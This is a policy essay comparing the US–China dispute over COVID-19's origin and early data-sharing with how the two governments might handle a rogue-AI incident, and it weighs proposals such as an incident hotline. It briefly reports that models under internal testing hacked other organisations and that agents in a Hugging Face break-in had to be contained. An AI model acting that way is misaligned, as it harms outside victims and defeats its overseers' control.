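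Both essays treat premise 5, the step from concealment to accusation, only briefly, although the unclear origin matters most directly here. They support it mainly by comparison with disasters whose cause was plain. Fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident could be traced to a Soviet reactor, whereas governments could keep arguing about the origin of COVID-19, and that doubt, on top of existing tensions, seems to have hindered technical cooperation. The US and China are already suspicious of each other's AI. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, describes how China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, after which the Chinese company Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. American officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models.

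The argument is almost entirely about China, which is a weakness because the next serious accident could easily begin in the United States. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models under internal testing had hacked other organisations, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Drexel and Kelley accept that American companies face a high risk of costly failures, but they think the danger is greatest in China. The companies' disclosures give some reason to expect more openness from the American side, but it would be unwise to count on this because the Trump administration has been vetting advanced models under secret rules.

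Other sceptics reach milder conclusions and don't base them on the pandemic. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks and crisis channels, but opposes enforceable limits on American AI companies because rivals could use them to catch up. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) expects little from AI regulations, particularly those China proposes. Someone can agree with both and still think the two governments would tell each other about a rogue AI.

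### The preparedness reading

People who favour preparation accept that the two governments failed in 2020, but they disagree about why:

1. The virus threatened both countries, and both would have gained by fighting it together.
2. They failed largely because their working contacts had decayed and they had no agreed way to exchange information while the cause was in dispute.
3. Governments that distrust each other can still arrange contacts and procedures in advance, since each does so for its own protection.
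4. A rogue AI would threaten both governments too, so both would have a reason to use these arrangements.
5. So if the contacts exist beforehand, the two governments can help each other contain an AI incident before they agree on who caused it.

Experts from both countries were already making the first two points in March 2020, in an online discussion among 11 Chinese and 18 American participants. The discussion is summarised in *No choice but to cooperate* (2020), by the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Li Bin, a professor of international relations at Tsinghua, contrasted the pandemic with a trade war, in which many people think that one side gains what the other loses. With COVID-19, Li said, "your loss is also my loss". Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, said that scientific collaboration between the two countries had fallen to its lowest point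 since the 1970s. The Wuhan lockdown was already two months old when Susan Shirk, a former American diplomat, proposed that Vice-President Mike Pence and Premier Li Keqiang, who were leading the two national responses, start talking regularly.

The same meeting also poses a problem for the preparedness reading. The quarrel continued even though many well-connected people on both sides saw the common interest. Self-interest was therefore not enough, and the reading depends heavily on premise 2, that contacts arranged earlier would have made the difference.

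The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, gives the clearest statement of premises 3 and 4 for AI. One of its headings reads "Mutual self-interest required, not mutual trust". It argues that the Chinese Communist Party wants to stay in power, and that a rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten its rule. The party probably thinks such a system is more likely to come from an American company racing its competitors than from a Chinese one. Beijing would therefore want to know how Washington plans to prevent this, whether or not it trusts the answer. The think tank proposed an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns, a shared definition of a genuine security threat, a regular working group, open publication of research on controlling AI, and a joint statement by the two presidents.

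Xiao Qian, the deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, addresses incidents of unclear origin most directly, arguing that when trust is low, one government could easily mistake a technical failure in the other's AI system for a deliberate attack. It may also have too little time and information to find out before it retaliates. Xiao suggests starting with designated emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and building towards something more formal. But in each country, companies and universities hold most of the technical knowledge, while governments have the authority to manage a crisis, so an official who answers an emergency call may not understand what the caller is describing.

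American researchers have put forward similar plans. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), in *Ahead of Beijing*, write that neither country can manage the risks of AI alone and that cooperating on them is not a concession. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want the two governments to develop "a habit of talking". The Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation in California, published both pieces. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing forum modelled on the two countries' existing talks about military encounters at sea. The governments would use it to agree definitions, exchange routine information, set up procedures for reporting incidents, and review incidents afterwards.

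A US–China hotline for AI incidents has had political support for some time. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, called for one two years before the governments agreed to create it. In October 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell, a senior Democrat, proposed a secure channel based on the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow (IANS, *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China*, 2026). These plans are usually modeled on nuclear and naval arrangements, and COVID-19 comes up much less often.

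Elmgren and Koh draw on public health in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, and they propose a restriction that bears directly on the 2020 dispute. Their channel would carry only factual, technical information and would exclude discussion of attribution. One government could report that a system was malfunctioning without accepting blame, and the other could reply without accepting its explanation.

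This could make help more likely even when suspicion remains. In the earlier calculation, a rival whose loss from helping an attacker (*C*) is nine times its benefit from helping in an innocent case (*B*) stops helping once it puts the chance of an attack above one in ten. If the channel carried only facts that an attacker could hardly exploit, and *C* fell to twice *B*, the limit would rise to one in three. But harmless facts may also be less useful, and if *B* falls in the same proportion as *C*, the limit stays at one in ten.

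History also gives some support for preparing early. When a crisis has led to an international agreement, five conditions have usually helped:

- an existing institution with technical experts and enough standing to bring governments together;
- clear evidence of what caused the harm;
- harm that crosses borders, so that several states have a stake;
- political incentives that favour cooperation;
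- workable solutions that governments can adopt quickly.

The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, had nearly all of these. Scientists warned in 1974 that industrial chemicals could destroy ozone, and others discovered the hole over Antarctica in 1985. Governments agreed on the treaty only two years later, because the United Nations Environment Programme had already built a framework for negotiation and the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes. COVID-19 harmed almost every country and WHO was already established, but the pandemic's cause was in dispute and political incentives discouraged cooperation. An AI incident today might cross borders just as easily, but no international body for AI combines technical expertise with the standing to convene rival governments.

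This suggests building such institutions before a crisis, as the preparedness reading recommends. But the evidence is limited to a handful of well-known cases, and the conditions overlap. The cases also concern treaties that governments sign after a disaster, whereas an AI incident would require help within hours or days. Preparing an institution or a procedure is also much easier than changing political incentives.

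The most serious objection to premise 2 is that the world had prepared for an outbreak. The International Health Regulations already set out what China had to report and how quickly, and China had spent heavily on its own warning systems after SARS. Defenders of the premise can answer that global rules are no substitute for officials and scientists who know each other, or that the rules were badly designed. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2022) gives the second answer and looks for remedies in the design of institutions. Either answer is reasonable, but it narrows the premise to the claim that only some kinds of preparation would have worked, and its supporters need to specify which kinds.

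### The disanalogy reading

The other two readings assume that 2020 is a useful guide. The case against this assumption is:

1. A past event helps to predict a new one only if the two share the features that produced the outcome.
2. The course of the COVID-19 dispute depended on features of outbreaks: doctors took weeks to recognise the disease, early traces disappeared, and state bodies controlled most of the evidence.
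3. AI incidents may unfold in minutes, leave digital records, begin in private companies and have no state behind them.
4. Some of these differences make a quarrel less likely and others make it more likely, and nobody knows how they add up.
5. So COVID-19 should hardly change anyone's expectations about an AI incident.

This reading has fewer obvious advocates. Its support comes mostly from general work on AI incidents that was not written to assess the comparison with COVID-19.

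Speed is the most striking difference. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* reports experts' warnings that the two governments might have very little time to act. The health rules allow a government up to three days to assess an event and notify WHO, which would be too slow in such a case. The two sides might do their worst damage by retaliating before any investigation had begun. But some AI incidents could go unnoticed for weeks. An intrusion that spreads quietly before anyone recognises it is rather like an outbreak. The Future Society (2026), an AI policy organisation, lists late detection among the main problems in its report on the 2025 Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI governance.

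The evidence would be different too, though not necessarily better. Computers can record what an AI system did, but the Future Society also found that companies inadequately document the systems they deploy. Records could help a foreign government only if the developer kept them and handed them over.

The role of private companies may matter more for the politics. CNAS (2025) calls the management of AI risk "a public problem in private hands". In Wuhan, the hospitals, health offices and laboratories all answered to the state, so foreigners could hold Beijing responsible for what they did. An American AI developer doesn't answer to the White House in the same way, and it might tell the public about an accident before telling the government, or tell nobody. Several companies may also share responsibility, such as one that trained the model, one that rented out the computers and one that deployed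 the system. Chinese companies may not be very open either. Only five of China's ten leading developers published safety test results alongside any release over the past year, according to figures from the research organisation Concordia in a column in Jewish World Review.

No state was behind the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Several American state attorneys general investigated OpenAI over it, and, according to Xiao, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain the agents. So blame fell on a company, and useful technology crossed the border without an agreement between governments. This is encouraging, but OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, and Washington might have reacted differently if a Chinese system had done the damage.

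It is also unclear whether an AI incident would be a shared threat in the way the pandemic was. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes a view in Beijing that the authorities could deal with a rogue AI by pulling the plug, shutting down the internet and detaining those responsible. A government that believes this will see less reason to accept help. It may be wrong, and the harm could spread regardless. MacCarthy and Schonander's *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026) cites a warning that a cyberattack shutting down much of China's manufacturing would have global effects similar to those of COVID-19.

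Yang (2026) defends the comparison with disease in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*. Nuclear weapons belong to a few states, are kept in known places and are controlled through a chain of command. Most AI risk has none of these features. Capable models spread widely through ordinary use. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many models, for example, Chinese models grew from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. Yang may be right about how AI spreads, but the political similarities matter more for predicting how governments would behave after an accident. Leaders under pressure at home have reasons to blame a foreign rival, whether the danger is a virus or a computer program. Proponents of the disanalogy reading have to explain why the technical differences would outweigh those reasons.

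### Questions that divide the readings

The three readings disagree about several matters on which there is evidence:

- Why was China slow to share data in the first weeks? Deliberate deception by the central government would favour the pessimistic reading. Confusion, or local officials hiding bad news, would leave more room for reform, though a line between capitals might not be the right one.
- Did the unclear origin cause the accusations, or would the two governments have quarrelled anyway?
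- Could any investigation have satisfied both governments? The preparedness reading needs there to have been a realistic design or an earlier moment at which one could have worked.
- How much did the quarrel damage the fight against the virus? Scientists and companies may have kept cooperating while the politicians argued, in which case even a bitter dispute over an AI incident might be tolerable.
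- When rivals have shared information about outbreaks and accidents, did they rely on contacts that existed beforehand, or did something else persuade them?
- Would the origin of an AI incident be easier to establish than that of a virus, and would the accused government accept the finding?
- Would the incident channel that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up carry useful information while each suspected the other of an attack?

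## Why China was slow to share data in the first weeks

By 5 January 2020, at least four Chinese laboratories had sequenced the full genome of the new virus. The government announced a new coronavirus on 9 January, released the genome on 12 January and confirmed on 20 January that the disease was spreading between people. The lesson for an AI incident depends on whether the information was held up in Wuhan or in Beijing. The records suggest that central control of information caused most of the delay and that frightened local officials made it worse. There is much less evidence that rivalry with the United States contributed in January.

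The fullest account is *China Confronts COVID-19* (Kang, 2021), a collection of Associated Press investigations from 2020 that draw on internal Chinese documents, interviews and recordings of WHO meetings. Many of the sources are anonymous. To protect them, the reporters would not give WHO the recordings, so WHO declined to answer questions about them. The US Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* (2020) compiles a chronology of the same weeks from public reports. The Independent Panel's 2021 chronology compares each step with the duties in the International Health Regulations. Xinhua's *China publishes timeline on COVID-19 information sharing, int'l cooperation* (2020) gives China's official timeline. The accounts agree on most dates and differ mainly in what they leave out.

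### From the first sequence to the public notice

On 24 December 2019, doctors at Wuhan Central Hospital took fluid from the lungs of a 65-year-old man with pneumonia and sent it to Vision Medicals, a genomics company in southern China. The company phoned on 27 December to say it had found a new coronavirus. It had assembled most of the genome and, according to Kang, shared the data with Wuhan officials and the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, a state institution in Beijing. Also on 27 December, Zhang Jixian, a doctor at another Wuhan hospital, reported that three members of one family had the same unexplained pneumonia. Zhang later said that three relatives were unlikely to fall ill together unless the disease was infectious.

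On 28 December Lili Ren, a virologist at the academy, submitted a nearly complete sequence, apparently from the same patient, to GenBank, a public database run by the US National Institutes of Health. GenBank's staff checked submissions for technical form, not for public health importance. On 31 December they asked Ren for more details and got no answer, and on 16 January the system automatically deleted the submission, as Mueller reports in *Before the coronavirus pandemic, overlooked clues from Chinese scientists*. Almost nobody knew of it until Republicans in Congress released documents about it in January 2024. Ren's sequence was "nearly identical" to the one GenBank published on 12 January 2020, according to a US health department letter quoted in the South China Morning Post's *China delayed publication of Covid-19 gene sequence in early days of pandemic*.

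On 28 December Ren, a scientist at a state institute, was trying to publish the sequence through GenBank, an American government database, so it is unlikely that anyone in Beijing had yet forbidden it. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Investigation Reveals China's Lack of COVID-19 Transparency* is therefore only partly convincing when it treats the submission as evidence that China withheld the sequence for two weeks. The ban came on 3 January and might explain why Ren never replied to GenBank, though Ren has not said so. GenBank's staff also missed the sequence's importance, though they had hundreds of millions of sequences and no reason at that point to look for a new coronavirus. Jesse Bloom, who later analysed the market swabs, told Mueller that work on prototype vaccines could probably have begun two weeks earlier if the sequence had been available.

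On 30 December, Wuhan's health commission sent the city's hospitals two urgent notices asking for details of all pneumonia cases of unknown cause. The commission demanded secrecy, but both notices were online within minutes. Gao Fu, the head of the Chinese CDC, learned of the outbreak from social media late that evening, according to a chronology from Oxford University Press (2024). Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital, warned former classmates the same day, using a colleague's laboratory report that wrongly identified the illness as SARS. Police reprimanded Li on 3 January. He died of COVID-19 on 7 February and became the best-known victim of the early secrecy.

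The commission published its first notice at 1:38 pm on 31 December, with approval from the national authorities. It reported 27 cases, seven of them serious. Chinese news sites had run the story that morning, and 39 minutes before the notice appeared, someone posted a machine translation on ProMED, an American service that collects early reports of outbreaks. WHO's headquarters learned of the outbreak from ProMED and its China office from the notice on the commission's website, according to Channels TV's *Ten key moments in WHO's Covid-19 response* (2021). So WHO learned of the outbreak on the day it became public, but not from a notification by the Chinese government.

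### The order of 3 January and the release of the genome

On 1 January, WHO formally asked China to verify the outbreak. China answered two days later, reporting 44 cases and no deaths. By then the Wuhan Institute of Virology (2 January) and the Chinese CDC (3 January) had sequenced the whole genome. The Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences did so early on 5 January. Later that day, Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai finished its own sequence, from a sample received on 3 January. Zhang submitted it to GenBank, where it was pending review, and warned the National Health Commission, China's health ministry, that the virus resembled SARS and probably spread through the airways.

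On 3 January, the National Health Commission confidentially ordered laboratories to destroy their samples or send them to designated institutes, and forbade them to publish anything about the virus without permission. According to the Los Angeles Times' *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020), commission officials later said they wanted to prevent an accidental release of an unknown germ and to have four state laboratories identify it in parallel so that the results would be consistent.

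Both reasons are plausible for the first few days. During the SARS epidemic some Chinese scientists wrongly blamed chlamydia, a bacterium, and finding a new virus in a patient does not prove that it caused the illness. But three government laboratories had full sequences by 5 January. Comparing them should not have taken another week, and concern about handling live virus did not justify withholding the sequences, which are text files.

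Some of the motives Kang describes were unrelated to safety. The Chinese CDC promoted staff for publishing in prestigious journals, and people familiar with the agency said its researchers wanted to be first. The agency also gave its test designs to three little-known Shanghai companies with ties to its officials. Two people who knew of the deals said each company had paid a million yuan (about $146,600), though the head of one company denied paying. The secrecy protected these companies' head start, because competitors needed the genome or a virus sample to design their own tests.

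The Wall Street Journal reported the discovery of a new coronavirus on 8 January, and Chinese state media confirmed it the next day, but China still had not released the genome. Scientists in Thailand had partly sequenced a virus from a traveller who had flown in from Wuhan, but without the genome they could not tell whether it was the same virus.

On the morning of 11 January Edward Holmes, a virologist at the University of Sydney, posted the genome on an open website on behalf of Zhang's team. The Thai sequence matched it. The three government laboratories then worked overnight to get their own sequences approved, and published them by 12 January. That day the authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification". The release had angered officials at the Chinese CDC, according to three people who spoke to the Associated Press, but it is not certain that this was why the laboratory was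 closed. Xinhua's timeline omits Zhang's release and starts its account of the genome's publication on 12 January.

### Two weeks without a new case

Wuhan's health commission reported 59 cases on 5 January. It then published nothing until 11 January, when it lowered the total to 41, and the total didn't change until 16 January. During this time, hundreds of people with the disease were arriving at hospitals in Wuhan and elsewhere. The city held its annual political congress from 6 to 10 January, and the province held its own from 12 to 17 January.

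Testing rules would have kept the case count low even if officials were not covering up cases for the benefit of the two congresses, as the timing suggests they may have been. Hospitals could confirm a case only by sending the patient's sample to a designated laboratory in Beijing for full sequencing. Expert teams from the capital searched mainly for severe pneumonia among people who had visited the Huanan market, so they missed milder cases and anyone infected elsewhere. The second team found no clear sign that the disease was spreading between people, although more than half a dozen doctors and nurses had fallen ill by the time it left. In Shenzhen, hundreds of miles away, the microbiologist Yuen Kwok-yung confirmed the virus in six members of one family on 12 January and reported it to disease-control offices "of all levels", including Beijing. Shenzhen did not record its first official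 case until a week later.

Thailand's confirmation of a case on 13 January seems to have changed minds in Beijing. On 14 January Ma Xiaowei, the head of the National Health Commission, told provincial officials in a confidential teleconference that the outbreak was the most severe challenge since SARS. A memo of the meeting, obtained by the Associated Press, states that clusters of cases suggested possible spread between people, and includes an order for all regions to prepare for a pandemic. On 15 January the Chinese CDC raised its internal alert to the highest level, but the head of its emergency centre told state television that the risk of sustained spread between people was low.

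The government maintained this public position for six days. On 18 January, a Wuhan community of 40,000 households held its traditional mass Lunar New Year banquet. More than 3,000 people caught the virus between 14 and 20 January, according to the estimate in Kang. On 20 January, Zhong Nanshan, a doctor famous for his work on SARS, announced on television that the disease was spreading between people and had infected medical staff. Xi Jinping made his first public comments on the outbreak the same day.

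Some experts defend the delay. Ray Yip, a former head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (US CDC) office in China, thought a six-day delay was not unreasonable, since officials were already doing the right things in private. Benjamin Cowling, an epidemiologist at the University of Hong Kong, pointed out that health officials who raise the alarm too early can lose credibility. A Chinese official also mentioned to visitors from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan on 13–14 January that the virus might spread between people, and a WHO expert mentioned this to journalists on the 14th. But people in Wuhan who were deciding whether to travel for the holiday did not get the plain warning they needed.

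China became more open after 20 January. The National Health Commission began publishing daily case numbers on the 21st, and WHO staff visited Wuhan for two days. Their hosts told them about a cluster of infected doctors and nurses but didn't give them the records showing who had infected whom. WHO's emergency committee met on 22 January and could not agree on whether to declare an international emergency. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, went to Beijing to see Xi on 28 January and declared one two days later. Health Policy Watch's *Lacking Resources & Authority, WHO Was Too Slow To Act Against COVID-19* reports that Helen Clark, who co-chaired the Independent Panel, said WHO's alert system seemed to come from an "earlier analogue era". She meant that software scanning public reports now detects outbreaks before governments formally report them, as ProMED's users did on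 31 December.

### What China shared promptly, late or not at all

The argument over China's openness often treats "the data" as one thing. China shared some of it within days.

| Information | Earliest date someone in China had it | When others received it |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster of unexplained pneumonia | 27 December | 31 December |
| New coronavirus as the likely cause | 27 December | 9 January |
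| Full genome | 2 January, in a government laboratory | 11 January from Zhang, 12 January from the government |
| Design of a test | 3 January | 10 January, to WHO |
| First known death | 9 January | 11 January |
| Spread between people | Suspected on 27 December; judged possible in Beijing on 14 January | 20 January |
| Samples of the virus | Late December | Not by 25 April 2020, as far as the US State Department knew |
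| Full records of the December patients | From January onwards | Still missing |

The public notice of 31 December was prompt, certainly compared with SARS, which China reported to WHO 87 days after the first known patient fell ill. In 2019 the gap was about three weeks, using China's own date of 8 December for the first patient. Chinese scientists also published several detailed papers in leading journals before the end of January, including one on the first 425 confirmed cases.

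China's first report to WHO nearly met the deadlines in the International Health Regulations. Wuhan alerted Beijing on 30 or 31 December. The rules allow 48 hours for assessment and another 24 for notification, so China had until 2 or 3 January, and it began informing WHO on the 3rd. It missed the 24-hour limit for answering WHO's request of 1 January. The more serious failure was in the follow-up reports that the rules also require. WHO's emergencies chief complained to colleagues that China was providing only the legal minimum, and the Congressional Research Service doubts that it always provided even that.

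WHO praised China's transparency throughout January while its staff complained about the lack of data. Its representative in Beijing, Gauden Galea, told colleagues that "they're giving it to us 15 minutes before it appears on CCTV", the state broadcaster. The recordings suggest that WHO hoped flattery would get it more data. This may have been sensible, since WHO had no power to demand data, but it also gave Beijing favourable statements to quote. Xinhua's timeline includes Tedros thanking the government on 24 January for its transparency.

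The Chinese government has since described the whole period as a success. The State Council Information Office's white paper *Fighting Covid-19* (2020) calls the weeks from 27 December to 19 January a "swift response". The 2025 white paper, as published by China Daily (2025), says that China cooperated with WHO from the start. Both descriptions have some basis, but they fit the notice of 31 December much better than the handling of the genome or the silence of mid-January. The most damaging gap is the records of the first patients, which investigators later needed to look for the origin and could not get.

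### The American offers of help

Gao told the director of the US CDC, Robert Redfield, about the outbreak on 3 January (China's timeline puts their call on the 4th). The China Project's *China publishes sanitized timeline of its COVID-19 response* points out that American officials have not disputed hearing this early. Redfield replied on 4 January by offering to send laboratory specialists and epidemiologists. He and Alex Azar, the US health secretary, repeated the offer in an official letter on 6 January, and the United States made it again on 27 January.

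The Americans wanted to know how long the virus took to cause symptoms, how severe the disease was and whether people without symptoms could pass it on. China had reported such spread, but Redfield said the US CDC had not had a chance to review the data, according to the South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus*. On 28 January, Azar publicly complained that China was refusing the team, but he also said China's response was significantly better than in its earlier epidemic, according to Fox 26 Houston's *China spurned CDC offer to send team to help contain coronavirus*.

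China gave no public answer to the early offers. On 30 January it told the United States that American experts were welcome to join a mission it was organising with WHO, and the United States thanked it the same day. The mission travelled in China from 16 to 24 February with 25 experts, including one from the US CDC and one from the National Institutes of Health. China therefore took 26 days to accept any American experts, and it was 43 days before they started work. The US CDC had also cut its staff in Beijing before the outbreak, which left the United States more dependent on an invitation.

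China's defenders say it was briefing the United States all along, 30 times between 3 January and 3 February according to the National Health Commission's *Timeline* (2021). The number of briefings is little evidence of what they contained, and the examples in the timeline are treatment and prevention guidelines and a link to a database that was already public.

Gao may have been franker in a phone call with Redfield on 8 January. Deccan Herald's *25 days that changed the world*, which relied on two people familiar with Redfield's account, reports that Gao became emotional after acknowledging that the virus was probably contagious among people. If they are right, the head of the US CDC heard this from his Chinese counterpart 12 days before the Chinese public did. Neither man raised the alarm publicly. The call offers some encouragement to people who want the two governments to build contacts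 before an AI incident, because two specialists who knew each other shared a crucial fact about the outbreak, but little happened as a result.

### Fear, control or rivalry

If local officials' fear of their superiors explains the delay, information should have stopped in Wuhan, and sharing should have improved once Beijing knew. Some information did stop in Wuhan. Gao had to learn of the outbreak from social media. On 2 January a hospital official told Ai Fen, the head of emergency medicine, whose laboratory report Li had passed on, not to discuss the cases with anyone, even at home. National television reported that Wuhan police had punished eight people for spreading rumours, and doctors across the city understood this as a warning.

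But the national government had its own experts in Wuhan from 31 December. Zhang warned the National Health Commission directly on 5 January, and the Chinese CDC raised its internal alert the next day. Kang could not establish whether local officials had failed to report new cases or national officials had failed to record them. Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, said on state television that he could disclose information only with authorisation. His claim was self-serving, but the city did need national approval for its first notice on 31 December.

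Central control explains more of the record. The National Health Commission issued the order of 3 January, and central agencies set the rules that made cases hard to confirm. National leaders also chose to say nothing for six days after the teleconference of 14 January. Their reasons are less clear. The memo stresses social stability in the run-up to the national political meetings in March, and Daniel Mattingly, a China scholar at Yale, guessed that the leadership wanted to wait and see. At lower levels, scientific credit and the test-kit deals were motives. The government also froze serious efforts to trace the virus's origin in the first weeks, amid political and scientific infighting, according to ABC News' *Takeaways from AP report on how the search for the coronavirus origins*.

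Officials tended to disclose information after someone else had. Wuhan's notices leaked on 30 December, and the public statement came on the 31st. State media confirmed the new coronavirus a day after the Wall Street Journal reported it, and the government laboratories published their sequences within about a day of Zhang's. This pattern is consistent with officials keeping information secret by default and releasing it when secrecy no longer worked.

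In January, Beijing mostly withheld the same things from everyone, whereas rivalry with the United States would have led it to keep from Washington what it was willing to tell others. WHO and the Chinese public had to wait for the genome and the warning about human spread, and the Chinese CDC hid its higher alert level even from many of its own staff. China's refusal of the American team is the best evidence for rivalry, but China had also left a similar offer from WHO unresolved for about two weeks, according to Gulf News' *Coronavirus*, and it barred Hong Kong scientists from a fact-finding trip to Wuhan. Rivalry may explain why Beijing preferred to receive Americans as members of a WHO mission. Nothing in the leaked memo or the recordings points to rivalry, though it may also have influenced leaders in ways the documents don't show.

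This supports the pessimistic reading, though not the version in which Beijing set out to deceive foreigners. A government that withholds a warning from its own hospitals is unlikely to give it to a rival, whatever agreements the two have signed. The motives were also ordinary enough that they could recur after an AI accident.

### When reporting pays

According to *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, prompt reporting requires both the capacity to detect an outbreak and the willingness to report it. China's capacity in 2020 was excellent, so the delay was mostly due to unwillingness. Anup Malani and Ramanan Laxminarayan built an economic model of states' willingness to report in *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (2011).

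In one model of outbreak reporting, a government has private but imperfect evidence of an outbreak and must decide whether to report it. Reporting brings medical help from abroad, but also restrictions on travel and trade. Other countries know that a silent government may be hiding an outbreak, so they may impose restrictions on suspicion alone. This can make reporting more attractive, because staying silent no longer protects the country's trade. Better tests need not lead to more reports, because a report based on a reliable test is more convincing and may therefore lose the country more trade. Rumours and press reports are useful because they can reveal an outbreak even if the government has not reported it.

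A simpler rule, which is not from Malani and Laxminarayan's paper and uses invented numbers, adds the fear of blame. A state reports if

A − T − qL > −cP

where

- A is the value of the help it gains by reporting;
- T is what it loses in trade and travel;
- q is the chance that others will hold it liable for the outbreak, and L is the cost if they do;
- c is the chance that the outbreak comes to light anyway, and P is the penalty for having hidden it.

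The left side is the value of reporting and the right side is the value of silence. Let A = 10, T = 6, L = 20, c = 0.5 and P = 4. Reporting is then worth 4 − 20q and silence is worth −2, so the state reports only if q is below 0.3. If exposure were certain (c = 1), that limit would rise to 0.4. If instead the liability were halved to 10, the limit would rise to 0.6. If only trade losses changed, doubling to 12, the state would gain nothing by reporting, even if q were 0.

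The value of q depends on what other people will believe. A government that is confident its laboratories are innocent may still keep quiet if it expects a hostile rival to blame them. An unclear origin makes silence more likely, since the government cannot prove its innocence. In the first weeks of 2020, however, q was probably not the main consideration. The first damages suits against China were still to come, and the memo of 14 January is about stability at home. Liability better explains what China withheld later, once other countries had begun to accuse it.

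The rule also assumes that silence protects a state from liability, which is true only while the secret is kept. If exposure brings the same risk of liability as reporting, silence is worth −c(P + qL), and with the original numbers the limit doubles to 0.6. The rule doesn't allow for delay or partial disclosure either, although China's choice was usually between telling some of the truth now and more of it later. Finally, it assumes that foreign help is welcome, but Beijing's treatment of the American offers suggests that it put a low value on A or counted foreign experts in Wuhan as a cost.

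Treating the state as a single person is the biggest simplification. A hospital manager in Wuhan who reported bad news risked their career and gained almost nothing from foreign aid, so silence could be better for the manager even when reporting was better for China. An AI incident would probably begin with a similar mismatch. The first people to know would be engineers at a company that would bear much of the liability and lost business, while others would get most of the benefits of an early warning.

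## Whether the unclear origin caused the accusations

For the first two months of the outbreak, neither government officially accused the other of starting it, although nobody knew where the virus had come from. The accusations began in March 2020, paused after the two presidents spoke, and resumed in April. Scientists learned little about the origin in that time, so uncertainty alone can't explain the timing of the accusations.

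### From acceptance to accusation

In January and February, Chinese officials treated Wuhan as the place where the outbreak began and named the Huanan market as a possible source. Few people objected to the term "Wuhan virus". According to Think Global Health, China had also never disputed that the flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968, SARS and the H7N9 bird flu of 2013 began on its territory. Stories that the virus was an American weapon were already circulating on Chinese social media in early February, but state newspapers and large internet companies published articles to refute them. After Senator Tom Cotton linked the virus to a Wuhan laboratory, Cui Tiankai, China's ambassador in Washington, called such talk "absolutely crazy".

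The governments quarrelled about other things in these weeks. On 31 January the United States barred entry to most foreigners who had recently been in China, and the Chinese foreign ministry accused it of spreading panic. On 19 February China expelled three Wall Street Journal reporters over a headline that called the country the "real sick man of Asia".

On 27 February Zhong Nanshan, the doctor who had announced that the disease was spreading between people, said that its first detection in China did not mean it had originated there. He gave no evidence. Zhang Wenhong, a leading infectious-disease specialist in Shanghai, disagreed in an interview with China Daily, but the passage later disappeared from the newspaper's website. On 4 March Zhao Lijian, a foreign ministry spokesman, cited Zhong to argue that nobody had proved China was the origin. By then China had nearly brought its outbreak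 under control while American cases were climbing. The Communist Party wanted to present this contrast as proof that its system worked better, which was harder if the pandemic had begun with the party's own mistakes.

Mike Pompeo, the US secretary of state, kept saying "Wuhan virus" after WHO had named the disease COVID-19, and China called this a "despicable practice". On 12 March (13 March in some accounts) Zhao suggested on Twitter that the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan. He also hinted at an accident at Fort Detrick, the army base in Maryland. The Soviet Union had spread a similar claim in the 1980s, that scientists at Fort Detrick had created the AIDS virus. On 16 March President Trump began to write "Chinese virus", and three days later a photograph of his briefing notes showed "Corona" crossed out and "Chinese" written in.

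Both sides then backed off. In an interview broadcast on 22 March, Cui stood by his earlier remark, in effect disowning Zhao's theory. Trump said he would put less emphasis on the term. The two presidents spoke by phone on 27 March, Beijing time, and Trump wrote afterwards that the countries were working closely together. In early April, Zhao said his tweets were a reaction to American politicians who had stigmatised China.

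The truce lasted about three weeks. In mid-April Trump said his government was looking into whether the virus had come from a laboratory in Wuhan, and on 30 April he said he had seen evidence that gave him a high degree of confidence that it had. The same day, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence said the intelligence agencies were still examining the question. In early May Pompeo claimed there was "enormous evidence" for a laboratory origin. Think Global Health reported that people who had seen the intelligence said in private that it was mainly circumstantial. China brought up Fort Detrick again, and in August its foreign ministry demanded that the United States explain its military biological work abroad.

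The accusations continued after Trump's first term. In May 2021 President Biden ordered a 90-day intelligence review that covered a possible laboratory origin, and Zhao responded by asking what secrets were in Fort Detrick and in more than 200 American laboratories around the world. Trump, by then out of office, demanded $10 trillion in reparations from China.

### Australia's call for an inquiry

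In April 2020 Australia became the first country to call publicly for an international investigation of the virus's origin. Its prime minister, Scott Morrison, suggested giving health investigators powers like those of weapons inspectors. He did not accuse China of a laboratory accident and said he had no evidence of one. China's ambassador in Canberra replied that Chinese consumers might stop buying Australian beef and wine.

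On 12 May China suspended imports from four Australian abattoirs. A week later it imposed tariffs of about 80% on Australian barley, and over the following months it also restricted wine, coal, cotton, timber and lobsters. It lifted the last of the major restrictions in 2024. Beijing gave technical or commercial reasons for each measure, and some of those reasons predated the pandemic. For example, it had opened its investigation into barley prices in November 2018.

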